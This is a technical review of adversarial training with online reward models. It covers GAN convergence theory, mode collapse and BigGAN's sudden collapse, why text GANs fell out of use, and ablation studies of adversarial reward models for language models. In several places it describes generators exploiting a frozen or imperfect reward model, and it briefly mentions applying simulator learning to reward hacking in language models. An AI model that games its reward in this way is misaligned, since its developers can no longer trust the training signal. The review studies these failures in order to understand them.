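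Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained image GANs. They ran three standard methods on two datasets for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the reward model and trained the generator for up to 10,000 more. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six cases the objective improved rapidly while the images lost all their quality. Training had produced good generators without reaching an equilibrium, and they had stayed good only because the reward model kept being updated. The same might happen if a developer froze the last online reward model and continued training.

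For such cases they proposed a weaker condition, the *proximal equilibrium*, which lets the reward model adjust slightly after each possible change in the generator:

$$V^{\text{prox}}(G,D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G,\tilde D)-\|\tilde D-D\|^2$$

Here $V$ is the original objective, $G$ is the generator and $\tilde D$ is the adjusted reward model. A change in the generator counts as an improvement only if it still improves the objective after the reward model adjusts. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes a range of such conditions, which differ in how strongly they penalize adjustment. An infinite penalty gives the ordinary equilibrium, while no penalty gives a game in which the generator moves first and the reward model responds perfectly. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN satisfies the proximal condition.

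### A perfect reward model gives no useful gradient

The ideal result requires a perfect reward model in each round, but a perfect reward model can stop the generator from learning. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed image generators that turn a few random numbers into many more pixel values. If 100 random numbers determine 12,288 pixel values, the possible images form a thin surface inside the space of all images. Natural images also seem to lie close to a thin surface.

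Two such surfaces generally overlap very little, even when close together. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that some reward model can then separate reference and generated outputs perfectly and be flat around almost all of them. Their theorem assumes that the surfaces don't line up perfectly anywhere and that each distribution spreads its probability continuously along its surface. A tiny random shift of each surface satisfies the first assumption.

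They also bounded the gradient that reaches the generator in the original game:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D)]\big\| < M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ is again the generator's weights, $M$ bounds how sensitive the generator's outputs are to those weights, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the reward model is from perfect, counting errors in both its scores and its slopes. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gradient is at most about $0.01M$.

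To test this, they trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new reward model from scratch. The reward model reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images looked good. In one case the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 reward model updates. Weng calls this a dilemma, because a bad reward model misleads the generator and a very good one barely trains it.

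Maximising $\log D$ avoids the vanishing gradient but introduces other problems. For distributions with densities and a perfect reward model, Arjovsky and Bottou showed that this update follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(q\,\|\,p)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference that ranges from 0 to $\log 2$. The KL term heavily penalises the generator for producing outputs that are rare in the reference set, but penalises it little for omitting outputs that the set contains. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, a generator that produces only A has a KL term of 0.69 and a total of 0.26. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training would give it an infinite loss for dropping B and C. The JSD term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart.

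If the reward model's errors are random noise, the update can also become unstable. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the update has infinite variance when the errors in scores and slopes are independent, an assumption they consider too strong. In their experiments, the size and variance of the gradients grew as the reward model improved, except when the GAN had already converged.

They proposed using the Wasserstein distance, which still works when distributions don't overlap. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the two-number game, JSD is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than 0, so it doesn't show which way to change $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as $\theta$ approaches 0.

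The Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, uses this distance by limiting the steepness of the reward model:

$$\min_q\;\max_{\|D\|_{\text{Lip}}\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[D(x)]$$

The condition under the maximum means that the scores of two outputs can differ by no more than the distance between those outputs. The scores of a fully trained reward model then rise towards the reference outputs, even from far away.

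This solves the problem of vanishing gradients, but convergence still requires the reward model to keep up with the generator. In the two-number game, the best slope jumps from one limit to the other as $\theta$ crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the game generally fails to converge with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of reward-model updates per generator update. They found the same for WGAN-GP, a popular version with a different gradient penalty, although it has worked well in practice.

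### A weak reward model can accept a narrow generator

A reward model of limited capacity can fail in the opposite way. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered a generator that has memorised a finite sample from the reference distribution and reproduces nothing else. They proved that a reward model with $N$ parameters can improve its objective by at most $\varepsilon$ over blind guessing if the sample has roughly

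$$m \approx \frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

outputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires a bounded, smooth version of the training objective and a reward model that changes smoothly with its weights. More reference data would not help, because the limit comes from the size of the reward model.

The two distributions can remain as far apart as standard measures allow. For example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between a normal distribution and a finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the maximum. The reward model still scores every input at about 1/2, and its accuracy is close to 50%, as in the ideal result.

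However, for a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, the size of GAPO's, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem's formula gives 40 billion distinct outputs. A generator with that much variety would hardly look collapsed, so the theorem shows that collapse can escape detection in principle, but not that severe collapse will.

This is more worrying for a generator that responds to prompts. If we treat each prompt and its response as one output, a memorised sample could contain billions of different prompts with only one response to each. The generator would have no variety within each prompt, but it would still pass the reward model because its outputs would vary enough across prompts.

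Arora and colleagues also proved that such a state can be an approximate equilibrium, in which neither model can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing alone. This equilibrium pairs a mixture of about $N/\varepsilon^2$ small generators, again ignoring constants and logarithms, with a reward model that always outputs 1/2. The small generators must be able to produce any single output almost exactly. A single network with about $N^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters can replace the mixture. They proved only that the equilibrium exists, and they stress that ordinary training might not find it.

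In experiments on small colour images, mixtures of five generators and five reward models raised the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with about as many parameters as the whole mixture reached 7.34.

In *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017) hypothesised that generators collapse when training settles into bad local equilibria, where the reward model often has steep slopes around some reference outputs. Their gradient penalty, DRAGAN, reduced collapse in their experiments but does not make the two-number game converge, so avoiding bad equilibria and converging to a good one are separate problems.

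### Recent guarantees

R3GAN, an image GAN that Huang and colleagues published in January 2025, combines penalties with a change to the game. Its loss pairs each generated output with a reference output and depends on the difference between their scores. In the two-number game the reference score is always 0, so this difference is still $\psi\theta$ and the rotation remains. R3GAN therefore adds both R1 and R2, and Huang and colleagues proved local convergence under conditions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

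*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies adversarial training to mathematical reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. In the paper's method, APRM, the generator takes a correct step and tries to make it wrong while keeping it plausible. The generator receives +1 if the reward model accepts the wrong step, 0 if the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The reward model receives +1 for a correct classification and −1 for an incorrect one. An automatic checker determines which steps are actually wrong.

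Both models also receive a KL penalty and a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + c_H H(\pi)$$

$U$ is a model's expected reward, $\pi$ its current policy, $\pi_0$ its starting policy and $H$ the entropy. Juneja and colleagues set $\tau$ and $c_H$ to 0.01. Because there are finitely many possible outputs and $U'$ is continuous, a standard theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, possibly one in which the players randomise their choices.

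They also claim linear convergence, meaning that the distance to equilibrium falls by a constant factor per step. Their training method, optimistic gradient descent-ascent, uses the previous gradient to damp rotation:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $z$ contains the parameters of both models, $F$ is their combined gradients, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The guarantee requires the game to be "strongly monotone", which roughly means that the combined gradients always point back towards the equilibrium.

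The argument for this condition has a gap. Juneja and colleagues infer the condition from each model's objective being strongly concave (dome-shaped) in its own policy. That inference works if the two objectives are exact opposites, but APRM's are not. For example, suppose two players have objectives $xy-x^2/20$ and $xy-y^2/20$, where the first controls $x$ and the second $y$. Each objective is strongly concave in its player's own variable. Yet from $x=y=1$, both players gain by increasing their variables, and they move ever further from the equilibrium at 0. APRM's penalties are also weak compared with rewards of 1, so they may not prevent such effects.

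Even if the game were strongly monotone, the guarantee would apply to probabilities, not to network weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they do not claim to find the equilibrium. In practice, they train using PPO with sampled outputs and freeze each model while the other takes five updates.

Their proof that regularisation prevents mode collapse is also limited, because it shows only that every output keeps some probability, which can be tiny. With both coefficients at 0.01, a reward difference of 1 changes the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. A generator could therefore satisfy the theorem but, in practice, never produce most of its possible outputs.

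The finished reward model does seem useful. Juneja and colleagues used it to guide other language models, or solvers, which could make up to five attempts at each step. The strongest earlier reward model in their comparison was ReST-MCTS, which learns from solutions found by tree search. These are the unweighted averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Solver | ReST-MCTS | APRM |
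|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0 | 52.9 |

The mean gain is 2.3 points, compared with the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report. Some of their published averages don't match the individual results. For example, they report an average of 72.6 for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, but its five scores average 79.9. APRM never beats ReST-MCTS on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data, and gains most on the harder OlympiadBench.

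Removing the entropy bonus lowered accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B from 85.2% to 80.9%, and removing the optimistic updates lowered it to 79.2%. Removing both lowered it to 78.4%. This suggests that both help, though the results have no error bars and don't show whether training converged. When the trained reward model was used as the reward for reinforcement learning, Gemma-3-12B rose to 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with ReST-MCTS.

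A different kind of guarantee comes from Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They studied policies that train in a learned simulator and exploit its errors, much as a generator exploits a reward model. Their game trains the simulator against the policy that exposes its largest error:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_\pi \big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

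$V_\pi(M)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment $M$, with later rewards counting for less, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is the same total in the simulator $\hat M$. Dann and colleagues bound the average error between the two over many rounds. The bound depends on how well the best available simulator fits and on the learner's regret, which is its extra loss compared with that simulator. They also prove that a related procedure for choosing new training data converges to an equilibrium.

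The bound on the average error includes a factor of $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is now the discount applied to each later step. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 990, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The bound is therefore informative only if the simulator is very accurate.

A guarantee about averages also doesn't imply that the final models are good. In the alternating two-number game, the average of $\theta$ over a full loop is about 0, the correct value, but the generator keeps swinging between about −1 and 1. Developers normally deploy the latest generator, not an average over all rounds. Dann and colleagues suggest applying their framework to reward hacking in language models, but developers would then need to compare the simulator regularly with the true reward, which usually means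 collecting more human judgements.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

Many of these results rely on small changes to an output, which text doesn't allow. R1 measures how the score changes as an output moves slightly, and the Wasserstein GAN limits how fast the score can change. Developers could apply either idea to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. But the generator produces whole tokens, not points between them, so the convergence proofs don't carry over directly.

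A generator trained with reinforcement learning doesn't need a slope at each output, but it still learns almost nothing from a perfect reward model if every sample scores close to 0. Some algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divide the differences between scores by the scores' standard deviation. This restores the size of the update, but if the remaining differences are mostly noise, it also amplifies the noise.

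Language models have one theoretical advantage, which is that they normally give every possible text some probability, so the reference and generated distributions overlap. If the reward model could set the score $s$ of each output separately, with $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$, the GAN objective itself would damp each score near the equilibrium with strength $p(x)/2$, much as a gradient penalty does. This damping is substantial for A, B and C, whose probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.5. For a page of text, $p(x)$ is so small that the damping is negligible, unless the reward model generalises well across similar texts.

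The local convergence theorems also assume that training starts near the equilibrium and that the generator can match the reference distribution. A fine-tuned language model may start far from the equilibrium, with a style that the reward model can easily recognise. A KL penalty towards the starting model then prevents an exact match, although it can also damp rotation. If the reward is $D$ itself, or $D$ multiplied by a correctness score, the two models also no longer have exactly opposite objectives.

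The theorems for the two-number game and the gradient penalties use exact gradients, while PPO estimates them from a limited number of samples. With a fixed learning rate, the noise in these estimates can keep the models moving around an equilibrium they would otherwise reach. The mean score could look flat while the generator kept changing.

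## Controlled studies of image and text GANs

Theorems can show that adversarial training may fail, but finding out how often it fails takes experiments. Researchers working on image GANs in 2017 and 2018 could run them because a small image GAN needs little enough compute to be trained hundreds of times. Many of today's worries about online reward models go back to their results. Some of the failures they found can now be avoided, at least for images.

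### Settings, seeds and final scores

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017), which Gu and colleagues cite in the GAPO paper, reports the largest comparison. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested seven kinds of GAN on four datasets of images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The GANs differed mainly in their training objectives, and all but one shared the same network design. For comparison, they also tested an eighth model that did not use adversarial training.

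For each model and dataset, Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. They then retrained the best combination with 50 different seeds. They also ran a smaller search of 50 combinations from narrower ranges.

They measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, converts each image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features between reference images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

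$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID gets worse if the images look wrong or if whole kinds of image are missing. It can't detect copying, so a generator that reproduced its training images would score perfectly.

| Dataset | Best GAN, mean FID | Worst GAN, mean FID | Median standard deviation across seeds | Largest standard deviation |
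|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.7 (WGAN) | 20.3 (WGAN-GP) | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21.5 (WGAN) | 30.7 (LSGAN) | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.2 (WGAN) | 87.1 (LSGAN) | 2.0 | 47.5 |
| CelebA | 30.0 (WGAN-GP) | 65.6 (original GAN) | 2.8 | 4.2 |

After tuning, the choice of method usually mattered more than the seed. But the ranking of methods changed between datasets, with WGAN-GP worst on digits and best on faces.

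Hyperparameters could matter more than either. With its recommended settings, WGAN scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. Tuning lowered these scores to 55.2 and 41.3, drops of 99 and 57 points, while the best and worst tuned GANs differed by 32 and 36 points. Switching to another common optimiser while keeping the recommended settings raised WGAN's CelebA score from 97.9 to 216.3.

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the methods can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. They also found no evidence that any method consistently beats Goodfellow's version, in which the generator maximises $\log D$. Their table doesn't fully support this second claim, since WGAN has a lower mean than that version on all four datasets, though only by 0.1 on MNIST. They argue more convincingly that a worse method with many tuning runs can beat a better one with few, so a comparison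 of best scores partly measures how much computation each method used.

The standard deviations also understate how much runs can differ. Lucic and colleagues excluded outliers, most of which were severe mode collapses or failed runs. They scored each run at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so a run that peaked and then got much worse still received a good score.

Even small differences between seeds can change which of two similar methods scores better. On CelebA, WGAN averaged 41.3 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and DRAGAN averaged 42.3 with a standard deviation of 3.0. If the scores are roughly normal, someone who trained each method once would see DRAGAN score better about 39% of the time.

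A spread of final scores is therefore weak evidence about reward models unless each one had comparable tuning and several seeds. Ordinary seed noise probably wouldn't explain the whole range of final scores in the GAPO curves, but unequal tuning or a failed run could. FID applies the same standard to every run, whereas two online reward models can give different scores to equally good generators.

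### Sudden collapse in BigGAN

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes BigGAN, a scaled-up image GAN trained on ImageNet. BigGAN produced much better images than earlier GANs, but its training eventually broke down, and image quality fell from its best level to its worst within a few hundred iterations. This differs from mode collapse, in which the generator produces fewer kinds of output but those can still look good.

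With batches of up to 1,024 images, training stayed stable for a million iterations. With batches of 2,048, it did not:

| Set-up, batches of 2,048 | Iterations before collapse | FID just before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 732,000 | 12.4 |
| Network 50% wider | 295,000 ± 18,000 | 9.5 |
| Wider, with all design changes | 165,000 ± 13,000 | 8.5 |
| Original width, with all design changes | 371,000 ± 7,000 | 10.5 |

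The last three rows summarise eight seeds each. The collapse time varied by only 2% to 8% between seeds, so collapse was a fairly predictable result of the set-up. The set-ups with the best images collapsed soonest.

Brock and colleagues found that the most informative warning signs of collapse were the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in particular directions. In a few of the generator's layers, usually including the first, the largest singular value grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. Capping these values prevented the explosion but not the collapse, which suggests that the growth was more a symptom than a cause. The growth was also hard to use as an alarm because collapse didn't happen at a consistent value.

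The reward model's loss drifted towards zero during training, then jumped when training collapsed. Its accuracy was over 98% on the ImageNet images it had trained on but only 50% to 55% on held-out ones, so it had memorised much of its reference set. A reward model for text with the same problem would penalise good human writing that it had not seen.

Brock and colleagues suggested that memorisation might cause the instability. Once the reward model classifies the reference images correctly with high confidence, it learns almost nothing more from them. It could then drift towards labelling everything as generated, until it misclassifies many reference images and is abruptly corrected. Their tests of this were inconclusive. A smaller reward model gave worse images, and a loss that kept more examples active did not prevent collapse. But training on 292 million images stayed stable for hundreds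 of thousands of iterations.

They also restarted a run from checkpoints 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before its collapse, changing one part of the training each time. Before these changes, the reward model's learning rate was four times the generator's.

| Change at the checkpoint | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher learning rate for either model or both | Immediate collapse |
| Lower learning rate for the generator | Collapse came later, sometimes by over 100,000 iterations, but quality stalled or slowly fell |
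| Lower learning rate for the reward model | Immediate collapse |
| More reward-model updates per generator update | No effect, or a delay with stalled quality |
| Generator frozen | The reward model stayed stable and its loss fell slowly towards zero |
| Reward model frozen | Immediate collapse, with the reward model's loss rising above 300 from a normal range of 0 to 3 |

Doubling both learning rates at the checkpoint caused immediate collapse, although the same rates were normally stable when used from the start of training. A setting that works early may therefore fail later.

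The results for the reward model fit the theory that it has to keep up with the generator. When Brock and colleagues slowed or froze the reward model, the generator quickly exploited it. But giving the reward model an advantage didn't guarantee stable training, so keeping up seems necessary but not sufficient.

A strong enough R1 penalty, which flattens the reward model around reference images, prevented collapse. At the default strength of 10, it lowered the Inception Score by 45%. Even at 1, the weakest strength that prevented sudden collapse, it lowered the score by 20%. Brock and colleagues instead let training collapse and kept a checkpoint from before the collapse. This is reasonable if an outside measure is available to choose the checkpoint. A developer who watched only the reward model's loss would have seen it approach zero, then jump after the images had already deteriorated.

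### Counting modes

The most exact way to count modes is to build a reference distribution whose modes are known. In *VEEGAN*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) built one from eight small two-dimensional normal distributions in a ring and another from twenty-five in a grid. They drew 2,500 outputs from each trained generator. They counted an output as good if it lay within three standard deviations of the nearest mode's centre, and a mode as captured if it had at least one good output.

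The paper's own method, VEEGAN, adds a network that learns to recover the generator's random input from its output. The comparison also included ALI, which trains a similar extra network, and Unrolled GAN, which trains the generator against the reward model as it would be after several more updates. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Ring: modes captured (of 8) | Ring: good outputs | Grid: modes captured (of 25) | Grid: good outputs |
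|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 1 | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| ALI | 2.8 | 0.13% | 15.8 | 1.6% |
| Unrolled GAN | 7.6 | 35.6% | 23.6 | 16% |
| VEEGAN | 8 | 52.9% | 24.6 | 40% |

The plain GAN has the best quality score on the ring because it puts all its outputs on one mode. Only $1-e^{-9/2}$, or 98.9%, of the reference outputs would count as good, so the collapsed generator scores slightly higher than the real data. Counting modes alone is also misleading, because Unrolled GAN reaches nearly every mode in the grid mostly by scattering its outputs widely.

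Srivastava and colleagues say in a footnote that a plain GAN can recover all 25 grid modes with certain settings. A low mode count, like a poor FID score, may therefore be due to poor tuning or to a poor method.

Stacked MNIST is a harder test. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel. This gives $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible modes instead of ten, as *(α_D, α_G)-GANs* (2023) explains. A separate classifier identifies the digits in each generated image. The classifier in that paper is 99.5% accurate on single digits, or about 98.5% on all three if the errors are independent. Its errors can therefore make a generator appear to produce a few combinations that it never did.

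Srivastava and colleagues generated 26,000 images per model. DCGAN, a standard early image GAN, covered 99 of the 1,000 modes, VEEGAN covered 150, and Unrolled GAN, which had captured nearly all of the grid, covered only 49. *PacGAN* (2017) reported that a modified DCGAN reached all 1,000 in every trial. Its reward model judges several outputs together instead of one at a time. A group of near-identical outputs is easy to distinguish from a varied group of reference outputs, even if each output looks normal on its own.

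### The birthday-paradox test

Photographs of faces have no known list of modes, so Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number of distinct images a generator can produce. They used the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. They generated a batch of images, had a program find the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected those pairs for near-duplicates.

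If a generator produces $N$ images equally often, the probability of at least one duplicate among $s$ samples is approximately

$$P \approx 1-e^{-s^2/(2N)}$$

For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Setting $P$ to 1/2 gives

$$N \approx \frac{400^2}{2\ln 2} \approx 115{,}000$$

Arora and Zhang use the simpler estimate $s^2$, which gives 160,000. Either way, the generator had fewer distinct faces than its training set, which contains over 200,000 images. As a rough check, if $N$ is 115,000, 83% of batches of 640 should contain duplicates, and they observed duplicates in 90%. ALI needed batches of about 1,000, which implies roughly 720,000 distinct faces.

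The duplicated faces didn't match their closest training images, so the DCGAN had learned to make a limited number of new faces rather than simply memorising the data.

Good image quality didn't prevent this. Arora and Zhang also tested the generator with the best Inception Score on CIFAR-10 at the time. Batches of 50 generated cars contained duplicates at least half the time, which implies that the generator could produce about 1,800 distinct cars, compared with 6,000 in the dataset. For aeroplanes, duplicates were that frequent at a batch size of 500, which implies about 180,000 distinct images.

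*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the calculation assumes all $N$ outputs are equally likely. Suppose a generator produces one image 10% of the time but otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time, which would suggest only a few hundred distinct images. That estimate would be too low, but the duplicates would still indicate a real problem, since no reference set of faces contains one face 10% of the time.

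Arora and Zhang also ran a rough experiment in which they varied only the size of the reward model. The number of distinct faces the generator produced grew almost in proportion to that size, then levelled off. This fits the theory that a reward model of limited size can accept a generator with limited variety, but the experiment covered only one family of GANs.

### Image GANs by 2025

The more recent results show that mode collapse on these tests is avoidable. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing two losses on Stacked MNIST, using the same small networks. With penalties on both reference and generated images, training with the classic loss covered 693 of the 1,000 modes, and training with R3GAN's paired loss covered all of them. With only the R1 penalty, which applies only to reference images, training diverged early under both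 losses. The convergence theorem requires only one penalty, but it assumes that training starts near the equilibrium, and these runs probably did not.

Huang and colleagues then compared the full R3GAN with published results for other models. They also report the KL divergence between the generator's distribution $q$ over the 1,000 modes and a uniform distribution. This equals $\log 1000 - H(q)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$. The last column shows $1000\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, the number of equally common modes that would give the same divergence.

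| Model | Modes covered | KL divergence | Equivalent number of equally common modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 | 33 |
| VEEGAN | 150 | 2.95 | 52 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 | 756 |
| Adversarial score matching | 1,000 | 1.49 | 225 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

Adversarial score matching covers every mode, but so unevenly that its output is only as varied as an even mix of 225 modes. R3GAN comes close to an even mix of all of them. Even a perfect generator would have a measured divergence of about 0.02 with 26,000 samples, because of sampling error. The comparison between 693 and 1,000 modes isolates the effect of the loss, although it has no error bars. The table as a whole doesn't, because many of the older models used other network designs.

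Huang and colleagues measured recall on photographs, which is roughly the share of real images that the generator could have produced. R3GAN reached 0.57 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, a larger GAN with a slightly better FID (1.85 against 1.96). On 64-pixel ImageNet, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Huang and colleagues have not tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet or on large-scale generation from text prompts.

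They also warn about comparing FID scores. StyleGAN-XL's reward model includes a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the classifier used to compute FID was also trained on ImageNet. Earlier research found that this overlap can improve FID without making the images look better to people, so FID is not a fully independent measure for such a GAN. A similar concern applies to Gu and colleagues' Longformer evaluators.

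### Why text GANs fell out of use

SeqGAN, in which Yu and colleagues trained a text generator by reinforcement learning, inspired many variants. In March 2018, the survey *Neural Text Generation* still described its results as promising. Text GANs train on their own outputs, which was meant to address a weakness in maximum-likelihood training, the standard method for language models. That method trains a model to predict the next token of human-written text, so the model isn't trained to continue its own text, where one mistake can lead to another.

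Later that year, *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) argued that many of these papers had reported better quality while ignoring a loss of diversity. Lowering the sampling temperature $T$ of an ordinary language model also trades diversity for quality, with no further training. It replaces each token probability $q$ with one proportional to $q^{1/T}$, so common tokens become more common and rare ones almost disappear.

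Suppose ordinary training has reproduced the earlier reference proportions for A, B and C, and each output is a single token. At $T=0.5$, A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.66 and C's falls from 0.20 to 0.11. At $T=0.25$, A's share is 0.87 and C's is 0.02. If raters prefer A, the average rating rises even though the model has learned nothing new.

Caccia and colleagues varied each model's temperature and measured quality and diversity together. This gives each model a curve instead of a single score, and a text GAN is better only if it has higher quality at the same diversity. They found that maximum-likelihood models beat the GANs in this comparison.

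The following year, *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reported a much smaller gap. Its model, ScratchGAN, did slightly better than maximum likelihood on FED, a text counterpart of FID. Another pair of measures suggested that the maximum-likelihood samples were more diverse. ScratchGAN's text was slightly more consistent overall but less consistent from word to word. These mixed results gave developers little reason to take on the extra difficulty of adversarial training.

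### Starting from a large pretrained model

Early text GANs used small recurrent networks, often starting with ordinary training on the same limited dataset. Today's generators start from language models with billions of parameters and much broader training. This should make the reward more useful from the beginning, because the reward model can't reject every output as garbled. For example, GAPO's human raters were satisfied with 45% of Qwen's product descriptions before any further training, though a reward model might still reject them all for their style.

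A good starting model also makes a KL penalty more useful, because staying close to that model preserves much of its variety. But as with APRM, a weak penalty gives little protection. At GAPO's penalty strength of 0.01, fully optimising against a frozen reward model that scores between 0 and 1 could change the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, though training would normally stop long before that.

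The purpose of adversarial training has also changed. Text GANs were an alternative to maximum likelihood for modeling text in general. Methods like GAPO follow maximum likelihood training and have a narrower goal, such as satisfying every constraint in a prompt. Losing some variety may be acceptable for that goal, so the failure of text GANs doesn't imply that the newer methods will fail.

The comparison Caccia and colleagues introduced is still useful, with the fine-tuned model as the baseline. If Gu and colleagues used a temperature of zero for every model, GAPO's lead over fine-tuning isn't just an effect of lower temperature. Testing both models across a range of temperatures would also show how much variety the adversarial stage removed.

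However, repeating runs has become harder. Lucic and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments, which involved thousands of small GANs, would take about 6.85 years on a single GPU. With a generator the size of GAPO's, even a few extra seeds require a lot of compute.

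## Ablation experiments with language models

An ablation experiment removes one part of a method and repeats the training. If the new run fails in a recognisable way, the missing part was probably preventing that failure. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with online reward models for language and music. Most trained each version only once, so a small change in the final score is weak evidence, but some of the training curves changed so much that chance is an unlikely explanation.

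### A reward model that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, ran the broadest set of ablations. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), teaches a language model to reason from reference answers alone. The same language model serves as both generator and reward model. The generator reasons about a question and writes an answer. The reward model, which Cai and colleagues call a critic, receives the question with two answers, one generated and one from the reference set. It reasons about them, then either picks one as the reference answer or declares a tie.

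| Verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the reference answer | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the generated answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Reinforcement learning trains both roles in the same batches. Half of the reward model's training pairs are new, and half come from a replay buffer of all earlier pairs.

For the ablations, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on 635 held-out problems.

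| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| One answer judged at a time | 36.9% |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The same model scored 29.6% before training, 35.7% after fine-tuning on the reference answers, and 50.9% after reinforcement learning with a program that checked its answers.

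Cai and colleagues overstate their results when they call every drop significant. Because the test set is limited, each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the difference between two figures has a standard error of up to about 2.7. The drops from removing the replay buffer and from removing reasoning are about two standard errors, while those from removing the tie option and from using separate models are one or less. Modest changes to the tie rewards moved validation accuracy between 40.2% and 42.0%, a range about as large as the drop from using separate models. Cai and colleagues report no repeated runs with other seeds.

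The table may also understate the failures, and the curves are more informative. Cai and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, so a run that collapsed could still receive its score from before the collapse.

### Coin-flip rewards and the tie option

At the ideal equilibrium, a reward model that outputs a probability assigns 1/2 to every answer, and the generator stops changing. RARO's reward model outputs a verdict instead. If it can't distinguish two answers and has no tie option, its verdict is random, and so is the generator's reward of 0 or 1. The update then makes the answers that happened to receive 1 more probable.

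This would happen often on DeepMath, where the reference answers contain only the final result. When the generator solves a problem, its answer is indistinguishable from the reference. With ties, a correct answer can earn a steady 0.6 instead of earning 0 about half the time.

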